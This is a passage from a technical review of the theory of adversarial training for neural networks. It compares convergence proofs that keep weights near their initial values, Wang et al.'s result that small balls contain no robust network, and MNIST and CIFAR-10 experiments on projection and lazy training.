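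| Width, up to constants | max(R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, d²) | R⁴/ε² | polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ) |

Much of the last column's requirements come from proving that a robust network exists, which the other two theorems do not prove. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 is a fairer comparison because it also measures training against the best network in a ball. In both papers, the output can change by order R within a ball of radius R. Doubling R multiplies the R⁹ term in the projected theorem by 512 and the (R²/ε)²⁴ term in Theorem 5.2 by about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Theorem 5.2 also requires a width of at least order n⁸, while the projected theorem's width does not depend on n. The number of steps grows like R²/ε² in both.

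For ReLU, projection allows a much narrower network in these proofs. The choice of activation affects the width more than projection does, since a width of R⁴/ε² is enough for smooth activations without projection. These widths are all sufficient conditions, so the theorems do not show that unprojected training needs a wider network.

### Early stopping as a constraint

Zhang and colleagues bound only the training loss, whereas Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, use early stopping to bound the worst-case loss on new data. They train a two-layer ReLU network with plain gradient steps and stop once the weights as a whole are more than 2R_Z from their initial values in Euclidean distance, where R_Z is at least the distance from the initial weights to a good reference network. If the weights never get that far, training ends after a preset number of steps,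 t. The final model is the iterate with the lowest training loss under attack. This method again uses a ball centred on the initial weights, but training stops when the weights leave the ball, instead of continuing after a projection.

Apart from a constant factor on the reference network's loss, their bound adds three errors to it. One, of order R_Z²/(αt), shrinks as training continues. Another comes from the network not being exactly linear, and shrinks like m^(−1/6). The third is the possible gap between training and test loss, which up to logarithms and a scaling factor on the output is

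R_Z·(d + √(τm))/√n

where τ is the largest Euclidean perturbation. Staying close to the initial weights therefore reduces the bound on this gap in direct proportion. Extra width increases it whenever τ is above zero, so m has to grow more slowly than n. With m = √n, t = n and suitable step sizes and output scaling, the test loss converges to the lowest that any classifier can achieve.

Li and Telgarsky describe Zhang and colleagues' separation condition as strong and do not assume it. Their result allows noisy labels and overlapping classes. However, they assume that every training attack finds the exact worst case, which no known efficient algorithm can do. They also assume that R_Z is known, though they suggest that choosing the iterate with a validation set would remove the need to know it.

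Li and Telgarsky leave open whether early stopping is necessary. Their analysis adapts one for ordinary training by Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, which supports stopping with a one-dimensional example. When labels are noisy, a predictor that fits the training points too closely in each neighbourhood cannot reach the optimal test error. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, also find a benefit. In their bounds, early stopping reduces how much the trained network depends on any single training example. However, Li and Telgarsky use their stopping rule mainly to keep the network nearly linear, and they expect it to end training long before robust test error starts to rise in practice.

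### Analyses without a limit

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) project only the attacked inputs. Their theorem holds for two-layer networks of any width and any bounded initialisation, so it does not rely on the weights staying near their initial values. They assume that a linear classifier separates the data with a margin larger than the attack budget. They use leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero, and adapt the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early linear classifier. The number of training steps is of order 1/(g²ε²), where g is the margin minus the attack budget.

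The theorem bounds robust test error, but an attack counts as successful only if the network is wrong by more than a small threshold. Mianjy and Arora also replace the loss that the attack maximises with a mirrored version, which lets them prove that the attack converges. They acknowledge that data this simple do not require a neural network.

In this analysis, large weights increase the computation needed for attacks. The squared weight norm may grow in proportion to the number of training steps, and as it grows, the attack needs smaller steps and therefore more of them. In the worst case, this raises the total computation from order 1/(g²ε³) to order 1/(g⁴ε⁵). A cap on the norm would limit the computation per attack, but Mianjy and Arora do not need one for convergence.

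Two papers from 2026 also control weight growth in their proofs without projecting the weights. Feng and Paudice, who train linear classifiers, compare the weights at step t with a reference vector that grows like ln t. For fixed data and step size, the distance between the two grows no faster than √(ln t). The weights therefore grow so slowly that there is little need to project them onto a ball, since ln t only doubles between a thousand steps and a million. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent only until the weight norm reaches a fixed bound. Its proof uses a projection to truncate large random terms, but does not project the weights.

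Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, criticise Gao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Li and Telgarsky for relying on the lazy regime, which earlier work had proved to be at odds with robustness. They avoid this regime by starting the weights so close to zero that the first gradient step dominates them, and they use no projection afterwards. Their data form two clusters, with some wrong labels and many more dimensions than examples. Training drives the robust training loss to nearly zero, and for moderate attack budgets the robust test error comes close to the share of wrong labels, which is near the best possible.

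## Wang et al. (2022): why a small ball around the initial weights rules out robustness

The ReLU convergence proofs of Gao et al. and Zhang et al. both rely on the weights staying close to their random initial values. Wang et al. proved that for a wide two-layer ReLU network with high-dimensional inputs, a small enough ball around the initial weights contains no robust network.

### The theorem

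The network has d inputs, m hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_s a_s·ReLU(w_s·x)

The network predicts the sign of f(x), and its inputs have length 1. Each output weight a_s is +1 or −1 at random and never changes. The entries of each w_s start with variance 1, so a neuron's initial weight vector has length about √d. The ball is centred on these initial weights and uses the per-neuron norm, so each neuron's weight vector may move a Euclidean distance of at most C₀/√m, where C₀ doesn't depend on m or d. With 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and C₀ = 10, that distance is 0.32, or about 1.1% of the vector's initial length.

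Theorem 3.1 concerns any fixed input x. With probability at least 1 − γ over the random initial weights, every network in the ball changes its prediction when x moves by δ = η∇f(x). The sign of η depends on the current prediction, and its size is C₂/‖∇f(x)‖² for a constant C₂, which makes the length of δ of order 1/√d. The width must satisfy

max(d^2.4, C₃·log(1/γ)) ≤ m ≤ C₄·exp(d^0.24)

The probability refers only to the draw of the initial weights. Unless that draw is unlucky, the conclusion holds for all weights in the ball at once. Within the ball, neither ordinary training, adversarial training nor an exhaustive search could then find a network that is robust at x.

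Corollary 3.2 extends this from one input to a whole data distribution. With probability at least 1 − 10γ, every network in the ball has a robust error of at least 90% against an attack budget of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses the fact that a changed prediction always counts as a robust error, because either the old answer or the new one is wrong. By the theorem, the share of inputs on which at least one network in the ball resists the attack is at most γ on average. By Markov's inequality, this share exceeds 10% with probability at most 10γ.

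The corollary holds for any distribution on the unit sphere that does not depend on the initial weights. Drawing a random example from the training set gives one such distribution, so the same bound applies to robust accuracy on the training data.

### Why one gradient step is enough

The proof builds on a result about untrained networks from *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri et al., 2021). That paper showed that one gradient step on the input flips the prediction of a wide random network, because such networks are nearly linear in their input over large regions.

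A linear classifier f(x) = w·x with d standard normal weights gives the intuition. For an input of length 1, the output is typically about 1 in size. The gradient with respect to x is w, whose length is about √d, or 28 for d = 784. Moving x by 1/28, or 0.036, in the direction opposite to w therefore lowers the output by about 1, and moving it twice as far flips a typical positive prediction. If training adds a vector of length at most C₀ to w, the output and the length of the gradient each change by at most C₀. When d is large, a step of order 1/√d still flips the prediction.

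For the ReLU network, Wang and colleagues prove three bounds that hold throughout the ball.

1. The output has constant size: |f(x)| ≤ 2√(log(2/γ)) + C₀. At initialisation the random signs a_s mostly cancel, leaving an output of order 1. Moving the weights changes each neuron's signal by at most C₀/√m. Adding up m such changes and dividing by √m gives a total of at most C₀.
2. The input gradient is long: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ √d/4. This gradient is the sum of a_s·w_s over the active neurons, divided by √m. About half the neurons are active at first, which gives a length of about √(d/2). Moving the weights of active neurons changes the gradient by at most C₀, and neurons that switch on or off change it by only a small fraction of √d.
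3. The input gradient changes by only a small fraction of √d when x moves a distance of order 1/√d. With 784 inputs, a step of 1/28 turns x by about two degrees, and a random neuron has about a 1% chance of switching.

Suppose f(x) is positive and we move x a distance s against the gradient. If the gradient changes by at most √d/8 along the way, the output falls by at least s·(√d/4 − √d/8) = s·√d/8. Choosing s = 16·f(x)/√d therefore lowers the output to −f(x) or below. Since f(x) has constant size, s is of order 1/√d.

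The second bound requires that few neurons switch when the weights move. As in Zhang et al.'s proof, a neuron can switch only if its initial signal was close to zero, here within C₀/√m. There are at most C₀√m such neurons, plus a random fluctuation of order √m. In a layer of a million neurons with C₀ = 10, that is roughly 10,000, or 1%. The count includes every neuron that any weights in the ball could switch, so the proof covers all the networks in the ball at once.

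Both width conditions that involve d come from the third bound, which has to hold for every short perturbation. Wang and colleagues use a fine grid, as both convergence papers do, and the lower limit on m keeps the chance of failure small despite the number of grid points. Wider networks need a finer grid, which adds a factor that grows with log m, and the upper limit on m stops this factor from growing too large. The upper limit may therefore be a by-product of the proof and have no bearing on whether very wide networks are robust.

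The theorem is informative only for very large d. If C₃ and C₄ are 1, it requires a network with 784 inputs to have at least 8.8 million hidden units but no more than 141. These limits are compatible only once there are about three million inputs. The bounds on the step are also loose. With 784 inputs, C₀ = 10 and γ = 0.01, they allow an output of 14.6 and a gradient of length 7, so it could take a step of 2.1, about twice the length of the input, just to bring the output to zero. Much shorter steps were enough in Wang and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, so the scaling with d seems to hold well outside the range the proof covers.

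This proof works only for a radius of order 1/√m or smaller. The first bound depends on √m times the radius, so with a radius of larger order the output could grow with the width, and a step of order 1/√d might not be enough to flip its sign.

### Rescaled weights

Multiplying all the hidden weights by a positive number r multiplies f(x) by r and leaves every prediction unchanged. Wang and colleagues use this to extend the theorem from the ball to the cone of all weights W that have some positive multiple rW in the ball. Networks with weights in this cone have no robustness, even though the weights can be arbitrarily far from their initial values.

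The norm of the weights therefore doesn't make these networks fragile. A step of weight decay or a projection onto an origin-centred Frobenius ball shrinks all the hidden weights by the same factor, so neither can take a network out of the cone by itself. In the earlier linear example too, robustness depended only on the direction of the weights.

But the cone is very narrow. The initial weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of about √(md), and every point of the ball is within C₀ of it in that norm. With 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and C₀ = 10, the angle between the initial weights and any others in the cone is at most about 0.65 degrees. If training turns the weight matrix by more than this, the network leaves the cone and the theorem no longer applies, though the network may still lack robustness for other reasons.

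### Paired neurons and the initial function

These results seem to contradict both convergence papers. In the robust two-layer network that Gao and colleagues construct under Assumption 5.2, each neuron is at most R/√m from its initial weights, where R does not depend on the width. The ball that supposedly contains no robust network has the same scaling. Zhang and colleagues also construct a robust network near its initial weights.

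Wang and colleagues reply only to Gao et al. They note that Gao et al. simply assume that a robust classifier exists (Assumption 5.2), and suggest that this may be false if two differences between the settings, the smooth activation and the tied output weights, are unimportant. Like Zhang and colleagues, they object that the best network in the ball may be poor. They add that Gao et al. bound robust error only on training data, whereas Wang and colleagues' result concerns test data.

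The point about the benchmark is correct. The distinction between training and test data cannot resolve the conflict, because Corollary 3.2 also applies to a training set. That leaves Assumption 5.2, where the tied output weights matter.

Gao and colleagues pair their hidden units so that their outputs cancel at initialisation, which makes f(x) = 0 for every x. The input gradient is therefore also zero everywhere, whereas in Wang and colleagues' network its length is about √(d/2). This makes the second of the three bounds false at the centre of the ball, so the proof does not apply to Gao and colleagues' network.

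A simple construction shows that the theorem's conclusion fails too. Suppose that a unit vector v separates the classes, with v·x at least 0.2 for one class and at most −0.2 for the other, and that the attacker's budget is 0.1. Start from paired ReLU units. In each pair, move the unit with output weight +1 by (C₀/√m)·v, and the unit with output weight −1 by the same amount in the opposite direction. If a pair is active, its initial signals still cancel, but the two movements add up to 2(C₀/√m)(v·x). About half of the m/2 pairs are active on any input, so if the network is wide enough,

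f(x) ≈ (1/√m) · (m/4) · 2(C₀/√m)(v·x) = (C₀/2)(v·x)

Every neuron has moved by exactly C₀/√m, so this network is within Wang and colleagues' radius. Yet no permitted attack changes its predictions, because an attack of length 0.1 cannot change the sign of v·x.

With unpaired neurons, the corresponding movement adds the same (C₀/2)(v·x) to a random initial function. For 784 inputs and C₀ = 10, the random function has a gradient of length about 20, so an attack of length 0.1 can shift the output by about 2. The learned part contributes only 1 when v·x = 0.2. The attacker can therefore exploit the random function even though the rule the network has learned is robust.

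Assumption 5.2 also concerns the function space of an infinitely wide network, which does not include a random initial function, so Wang et al.'s theorem is not evidence against it. For the squared ReLU, Gao et al. can prove the assumption under their non-overlap condition, because the function space contains every sufficiently smooth even function. The radius R may still be enormous, so the assumption can be true but of little practical use.

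Another difference between the papers is unimportant. Gao and colleagues require attacked inputs to stay on the unit sphere, while Wang and colleagues' step moves them slightly off it. Without biases, rescaling an input to length 1 does not change the sign of the output, so the attacker could return the input to the sphere with only a small change to the perturbation.

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, also trace the problem to the initial function. They study regression with unlimited data and a quadratic target function, and measure sensitivity by the average squared length of the input gradient. They compare linearised networks with and without the initial function, and find that including it can make the trained model less robust if the initial weights have the wrong scale, because the model inherits the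 random network's sensitivity. They do not study adversarial training, but the mechanism does not depend on how training chooses the weights.

### A larger ball around unpaired neurons

Zhang and colleagues do not pair their neurons, so their result needs a different explanation. Their hidden weights start with variance 1/m. Multiplying them by √m gives variance 1, as in Wang and colleagues' network, and also multiplies the radius of the ball:

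√m · R/m^(2/3) = R·m^(−1/6)

Wang and colleagues' radius, C₀·m^(−1/2), is much smaller. With a million hidden units and R = C₀ = 1, each neuron may move by up to 0.1 under the first radius and up to 0.001 under theirs. The ratio of the two radii grows like m^(1/3).

Apart from the biases, this conversion makes Zhang and colleagues' network equal to Wang and colleagues' network multiplied by m^(−1/3), a scaling that does not affect predictions. In the converted units, the initial output is of order 1. Training can change it by up to √m times the radius, which is R·m^(1/3), or 100R for a million hidden units. The output therefore no longer has constant size, so the first of the three bounds fails. With 784 inputs, an attack of length 0.05 can use the random function to shift the output by about 1, which is small compared with a learned output of order 100.

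The table gives all three results in the units used by Wang et al. Their result is in the first results column, Gao et al.'s two-layer result is in the second, and Zhang et al.'s is in the third.

| | Unpaired start, small ball | Paired start | Unpaired start, larger ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial output | order 1 | 0 | order 1 |
| Movement of each neuron | at most C₀/√m | at most R/√m in the robust network | at most R·m^(−1/6) |
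| Largest change in output | C₀ | order R | R·m^(1/3) |
| Robust network in the ball | none, for large d | yes, under Assumption 5.2 | yes, if the data are well separated |

The theorems can all be true because they describe different sets of networks. When R·m^(−1/6) exceeds C₀/√m, the larger ball contains the smaller one, and the robust networks must be inside the larger ball but outside the smaller one.

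Zhang et al.'s proof uses the fact that networks in the larger ball are still almost linear in their weights, so a network can be lazy in the usual sense and also robust on its training data. Wang, Zhang and Arora's criticism of lazy-regime proofs is therefore too broad, since the 2022 theorem covers only a ball of radius C₀/√m around unpaired initial weights.

### Later theory on lazy training and robustness

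Wang and colleagues' proof covers only two-layer networks, and they leave deeper ones as an open question. They cite a 2021 proof by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri that random multi-layer ReLU networks have adversarial examples, but that result covers only untrained networks. Gao et al.'s convergence theorem for deep networks starts from unpaired random weights, so the best network in the ball around those weights might also have a high worst-case loss.

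Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analyse lazy training of ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers. Their model is the difference between two copies of the network with identical initial weights, so its initial output is zero, as with Gao et al.'s pairs. Training is ordinary regression on noisy data, without an attacker. The adversarial risk is the expected squared error after an attacker moves the test input by up to r.

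Their Theorem 4.2 shows that early stopping makes such a network as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. If the true function has smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and s is greater than d/2, the adversarial risk is at most of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r^(2·min(1,s))

for n training examples. No method can improve on this rate for every function of that smoothness. The first term is the usual cost of learning from limited data. The second remains even with unlimited data, because the true function may itself change within the attacker's reach.

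Early stopping again works much like a ball around the initial weights. It bounds a norm of the learned function, and if s = (d+1)/2, that norm also measures how far the weights of the linearised network have moved. The result therefore contradicts the idea that staying near the initial weights always prevents robustness. It is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theorem because the initial function is zero and the number of inputs stays fixed while the training set grows.

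Training for too long removes the benefit. Under Theorem 5.1, a network that fits noisy data exactly has an adversarial risk of at least order log(n·r^d), where n·r^d is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. This bound grows without limit if n·r^d does. To fit every noisy label exactly, the learned function needs a spike at each training point, and the attacker can move a test input to the worst spike nearby. Theorem 5.3 gives the same bound for any training time beyond n^(1+6/d). With 1,000 examples, five input dimensions, s = 3 and all constants set to 1, the best stopping time is about 43, and the theorem guarantees harm only after about four million.

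Adversarial risk can diverge even when clean performance is good. Hou and colleagues also study a modified kernel whose exact fit still converges to the true function on unperturbed inputs, because its spikes are so narrow that a random test point rarely lands on one. An attacker can find the spikes, so the adversarial risk still diverges.

Hou and colleagues found that adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued. They tested this on synthetic data in one and five dimensions and on a medical dataset with ten variables. The risk rose sharply on the one-dimensional data and levelled off at a higher value on the other two datasets. These experiments used the formula for an infinitely wide network, but a real network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, followed the same pattern.

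The results have little bearing on images, because for 784 inputs and r = 0.5, n·r^d exceeds 1 only with more than 10²³⁶ training examples. Hou and colleagues leave open the cases of high-dimensional inputs and training that moves beyond the lazy regime. They cite a 2025 analysis in which Fu and Wang found that prolonged adversarial training also eventually makes lazy networks less robust.

Outside the lazy regime, the initial function can disappear from the trained network. Dohmatob and Bietti analyse a two-layer network with squared activations that stochastic gradient descent trains to its global optimum. In the limit of many inputs and hidden units, the random starting weights affect neither its test error nor its sensitivity. Its test error, divided by that of a model that always outputs zero, and its sensitivity, divided by that of the target function, add up to 1. A network with at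 least as many hidden units as inputs learns the target exactly and is therefore exactly as sensitive. A narrower network may be less sensitive, but only by fitting the target less well.

*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a robustness bound in which the influence of the initial weights fades as training epochs increase, until only the final weights matter. It also finds that more epochs can improve clean performance while reducing robustness. The bound assumes a strongly convex loss, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the bound is weaker evidence about the networks practitioners train.

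## Projected adversarial training on MNIST: what was measured

Theorem 3.1 covers networks far wider than those trained in practice, so it doesn't by itself show what happens when an ordinary network's weights are confined to a small ball. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding weight projection to adversarial training, which limits how far each neuron's weights can move from their random initial values. They varied this limit (the radius), the attack budget, the number of inputs and the network width, and measured robust accuracy.

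### Data, network and algorithm

MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Wang and colleagues kept only the 0s and 1s, which left 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They resized the images to between 5 × 5 and 28 × 28 pixels, so d ranged from 25 to 784, and rescaled each image to length 1. They trained the network from their theorem, again keeping its weights within a ball centred on the initial weights in the per-neuron norm, with a radius V between 0.05 and 1. The attack budgets limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation and also ranged from 0.05 to 1, so the largest budget allowed a perturbation as long as the image.

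In the paper's Algorithm 1, the input attack takes 100 steps, each 2.5% of the budget. The steps total 2.5 times the budget, enough to cross the allowed set from one side to the other. The weight update uses a learning rate of 0.01. A PGD attack also generates the test inputs, and the reported accuracies are averages over five runs.

In the text, projection follows each gradient step, but in Algorithm 1 it is outside the loop over mini-batches, so it happens once per outer round. This probably makes little difference. With the logistic loss, a step at this learning rate can move a neuron by at most 0.01/√m, because the loss has a slope of at most 1, the input has length 1 and the network divides its output by √m. A neuron therefore needs at least 1,000 steps to travel 10/√m. If an outer round is one pass through the data in mini-batches of 128 images, it has 99 steps, so a neuron can overshoot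 a radius of 10/√m by at most a tenth of that radius before projection brings it back. With either schedule, the weights are inside the ball at the end of each round.

### The two thresholds

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the width at 1,000 and the radius at 10/√1000, or 0.316, and varied the number of inputs, d, and the attack budget. The networks were robust to smaller attacks, but robust accuracy fell to 0 when the budget was slightly above 5/√d, which is about 0.18 for full-size images.

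The other experiment fixed d at 784 and the budget at 0.2, and varied the width m and the radius. The networks became completely robust to the attack once the radius was slightly above 25/√m. Below that, robust accuracy quickly dropped to 0. The value of 25/√m is 0.79 for a width of 1,000 and 0.25 for a width of 10,000.

These movements are small relative to the length of a neuron's initial weight vector. With 784 inputs, the radius of 0.316 is about 1.1% of that length, and the threshold of 0.79 is about 2.8%. But if training moves every neuron by 1.1% in a coordinated way, the output can change by about 5. That is more than enough to correct the label of an unperturbed image, but the random initial function remains, and an attacker can exploit it.

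A robust accuracy of 0 is much worse than that of a network that answers "1" to everything, which would score 54% because 1,135 of the test images show a 1. Training in the small ball didn't find even this constant classifier. The theorem would lead us to expect this, because a constant classifier never changes its prediction and so cannot be in a ball where every network is fragile. The zeros are also firmer evidence than the successes, because an attack that changes a prediction proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, while a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one.

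The first threshold, 5/√d, is of little use for measuring the effect of the ball when the images are small. For 5 × 5 images it equals 1, and an attacker with that budget can cancel the whole image, so a network without biases outputs zero whatever its weights. A smaller budget of 0.71 is also enough to limit robust accuracy. Because pixel values are not negative, the angle between an image of a 0 and an image of a 1 is at most 90 degrees, and an attacker with this budget can move both to the direction halfway between them. The network then gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one, so no network of this type can have a robust accuracy much above one half at that budget, in a ball of any size. Since 5/√d is above 0.71 for images of 7 × 7 pixels or fewer, only larger images can show the effect of the ball.

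On full-size images, the second experiment used the same data and nearly the same budget, and a larger radius made the networks robust. Robustness at a budget of 0.2 is therefore possible on these images, but the small ball prevents it.

The two thresholds agree less well numerically. At radius 10/√m, networks are robust to budgets up to 5/√d. At radius 25/√m, they are robust to a budget of 0.2, which is 5.6/√d. By these figures, making the ball 2.5 times as large raises the tolerable budget by only 12%. The simple construction from the previous section, which adds a learned rule of strength C₀/2 to the random initial function, would roughly double the budget for the same increase in radius. Training may get more robustness from the small ball than that construction does, but it seems at least as likely that 5 and 25 only roughly mark where accuracy drops. The theorem gives only the scaling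 with d and m, not the constants.

Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness "may require going beyond the lazy regime", but with the number of inputs fixed, their second experiment can't distinguish leaving that regime from moving further within it. The radius of 26/√m still has the form C₀/√m, so the theorem applies with C₀ = 26. It still guarantees an adversarial example at a distance of order 1/√d, but with a larger constant, so a budget of 0.2 may no longer reach it.

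The result is compatible with the positive theory of Li and Telgarsky, who study the same network with its output multiplied by a constant ρ. In one version of their result, ρ shrinks like n^(−1/6) as the number of training examples, n, grows. A smaller ρ reduces the influence of the random initial function, but the weights must then move a distance of order 1/ρ to represent a given target. The distance Li and Telgarsky allow for the whole weight matrix therefore grows like n^(1/6). Under Wang and colleagues' limit, the whole matrix can move by at most C₀, regardless of the network's width or the amount of data.

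### Which accuracy projection left unharmed

Wang and colleagues remark that projection is uncommon in adversarial training but did not hurt test accuracy in their experiments, "perhaps due to the simplicity of the classification task". They don't specify there whether they mean clean or robust accuracy, so the remark is easy to misread.

The remark that projection is harmless can't be true of robust accuracy at every radius. With a budget of 0.2, networks have no robustness when the radius is below the threshold, but complete robustness is possible at a slightly larger radius. In the small ball, projection can therefore be harmless only to clean accuracy. At larger radii, it could be harmless to both clean and robust accuracy.

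Wang and colleagues plot only robust accuracy for the projected runs, so the best numerical evidence on clean accuracy comes from a separate set of runs without projection or adversarial training. Those runs used ordinary stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 and stopped as soon as any neuron had moved further than C₀/√m. They covered widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, with C₀ between 10 and 40. Every trained network had a test error below 1%.

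One of those settings has the same width and radius as the first projected experiment, so a ball in which robust accuracy is 0 at a budget of 0.2 also contains networks with clean accuracy above 99%. This makes the clean reading of the remark plausible but doesn't prove it. Unlike ordinary training, which fits weights to the original images, adversarial training fits them to attacked images. If no weights in the ball fit the attacked images, adversarial training may end with weights that fit neither set.

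In the unprojected runs, flipping a network's predictions also took larger perturbations when C₀ was larger. This can't be attributed to the larger radius alone, because training also stopped later. Projection lets training continue after the weights reach the boundary, so the radius can be varied while the length of training is held fixed. This makes it useful for experiments even if it isn't adopted as a training method.

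### From two digits to a harder task

The theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4, which is 8.8 million for 784 inputs and 2,300 for 25, so a width of 1,000 is too small at every image size in the experiments. The widest networks in the unprojected runs meet this minimum for images of up to 10 × 10 pixels. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence that the fragility extends to networks the theorem doesn't cover, which is arguably more useful than evidence that it holds where it has already been proved.

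Wang and colleagues defend their use of such easy data by pointing out that the tolerable perturbation still followed the scaling their theorem predicts. The theorem describes the worst case over all datasets, so networks for an easy task might have resisted larger attacks than it suggests. This is a good argument for the fragility result, but the easy data weakens the remark about test accuracy. Telling a 0 from a 1 takes so little learning that a tight limit on the weights may not reduce accuracy, though it could on a harder task.

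Some evidence from CIFAR-10, without an attacker, suggests that staying near the initial weights may reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 53% clean accuracy under ordinary training. Accuracy was nine percentage points lower, at 44%, in the lazy regime, where weights stay near their initial values. This regime was induced by rescaling the input to the final softmax (the function that converts outputs into probabilities). On two MNIST digits, staying near the initial weights left the error below 1%, but the CIFAR-10 experiment used a different method and did not confine the weights to a ball of known radius.

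Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) address the question more directly in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and then replaced it with its linear approximation around a chosen set of weights. They also subtracted the network's output at those weights, so the linear model's output there was zero. The table shows their results against an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

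| Centre of the linear approximation | Training of the linear model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | Ordinary | 34.11% | 0.00% |
| Random initial weights | Adversarial | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| Weights after ordinary training | Adversarial | 84.85% | 76.15% |
| Weights after adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.23% | 57.50% |
| None (full network, adversarial training) | – | 81.58% | 51.77% |

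With projection around the initial weights, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from the 34% reached by ordinary training to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. So when the available networks can't fit attacked images, adversarial training can also destroy the clean accuracy that ordinary training would have achieved. The under-1% error of the unprojected MNIST runs can't rule out this outcome.

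The random initial function can't be responsible for the failure, because Loo and colleagues subtracted it. Pairing the neurons, which gets around Wang and colleagues' theorem, might therefore not be enough on CIFAR-10. But the linear model's weights could move any distance in these runs. The runs measure how much worse a model does when it is forced to be linear in its weights, and a ball forces this only if it is small enough. Networks inside a ball that small would probably do about as badly.

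The same restriction worked well around trained weights. The linear model centred on ordinarily trained weights had a robust accuracy 24 points higher than the full network's. Loo and colleagues also ran ten epochs (passes through the data) of adversarial training and then switched to unperturbed images. A linear model centred on the weights at that point reached 62.09% robust accuracy, while networks that continued with ordinary gradient steps ended near 45%. Clean accuracy was about 82% in both cases. These results suggest that holding a network near weights that already encode useful features can preserve robustness, at least against this attack. Loo and colleagues warn that the attack was designed for ordinary networks and may be less effective against linear approximations, so the 76% figure in particular could be too high.

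The timing of changes during training also suggests that the initial weights are a poor centre for the ball. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) tracks the network's tangent kernel during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The kernel changed quickly in the first ten epochs, stayed almost constant until about epoch 100, and changed again after the learning rate dropped. A tight ball around the initial weights would block the early changes, when the network acquires most of its features. A ball centred on the weights at epoch 10 might do little harm for the next 90 epochs. However, the weights may keep moving while the kernel is stable, so only an experiment with such a ball could confirm this.

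### What a sweep of radii on CIFAR-10 would need

No one appears to have published such an experiment for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues list the relationship between robust error and distance from the initial weights as a question for future work.

A useful sweep would start with radii so small that even clean accuracy suffers and continue until the projection never changes the weights. With the same random seeds, the last setting should reproduce ordinary adversarial training, providing a proper baseline for the "did not hurt" comparison. Clean and robust accuracy should be reported for each run on both training and test images. If robust accuracy is low only on test images, the problem is generalisation, but if it is also low on training images, the norm ball may contain no robust network or training may have failed to find one.

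Separating the possible causes would require experiments with the ball centred on different sets of weights. Comparing paired and unpaired initial weights as centres would show how much of the damage comes from the random initial function. Centring the ball on weights from an earlier training run would show whether the damage comes from the ball's size or its location.

The learning rate also has to suit the radius. A small fixed step may never reach the boundary of a large ball, and a large one may cross the boundary of a small ball at every update. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) avoids this by making each weight step proportional to the radius. It compares Frobenius balls, spectral balls and boxes that limit each entry, all centred on the origin, with radii matched to give the same worst-case bound. It measures a certified radius, a distance within which the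 prediction provably can't change. Both the step scaling and the radius matching would apply directly to adversarial training in a ball around the initial weights.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in most convolutional networks using running averages, is another complication. Changes in these averages can alter the network's behaviour even if the weights don't change. In the experiment that switched to unperturbed images, Loo and colleagues found that letting the averages change lowered the linear model's robust accuracy from 62.09% to 19.45%. A sweep would have to freeze the averages or use a network without them, because otherwise the radius would limit only part of what training changes.

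Changing every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 255, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, moves an image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, or roughly 6% of a typical image's length. Extrapolating the MNIST threshold of 5/√d to 3,072 inputs gives 9%. If the constant carried over, even the small ball would allow robustness at the usual budget. Loo and colleagues' results around the initial weights make that doubtful, because their linear models failed at half the usual budget. A sweep should therefore include several budgets above and below 9%, and any network that seems robust should be tested with stronger attacks than the one used in training.

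## Weight norms and the gap between robust training and test accuracy

The convergence proofs use a weight limit to control the training loss, but the strongest argument for limiting weight norms comes from a separate line of theory about performance on new data. Adversarially trained networks often fit attacked training images almost perfectly but do far worse on attacked test images. This difference in accuracy is called the robust generalisation gap. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a ResNet with a robust accuracy of about 96% on the CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on the test images.

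Yin and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, restricting the weights to a smaller ball lowers an upper bound on the gap between robust training and test accuracy. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks. Both papers centre the ball on the origin and test the idea with weight penalties instead of projection.

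### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. For a set H of loss functions and n training examples, it is

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ·h(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

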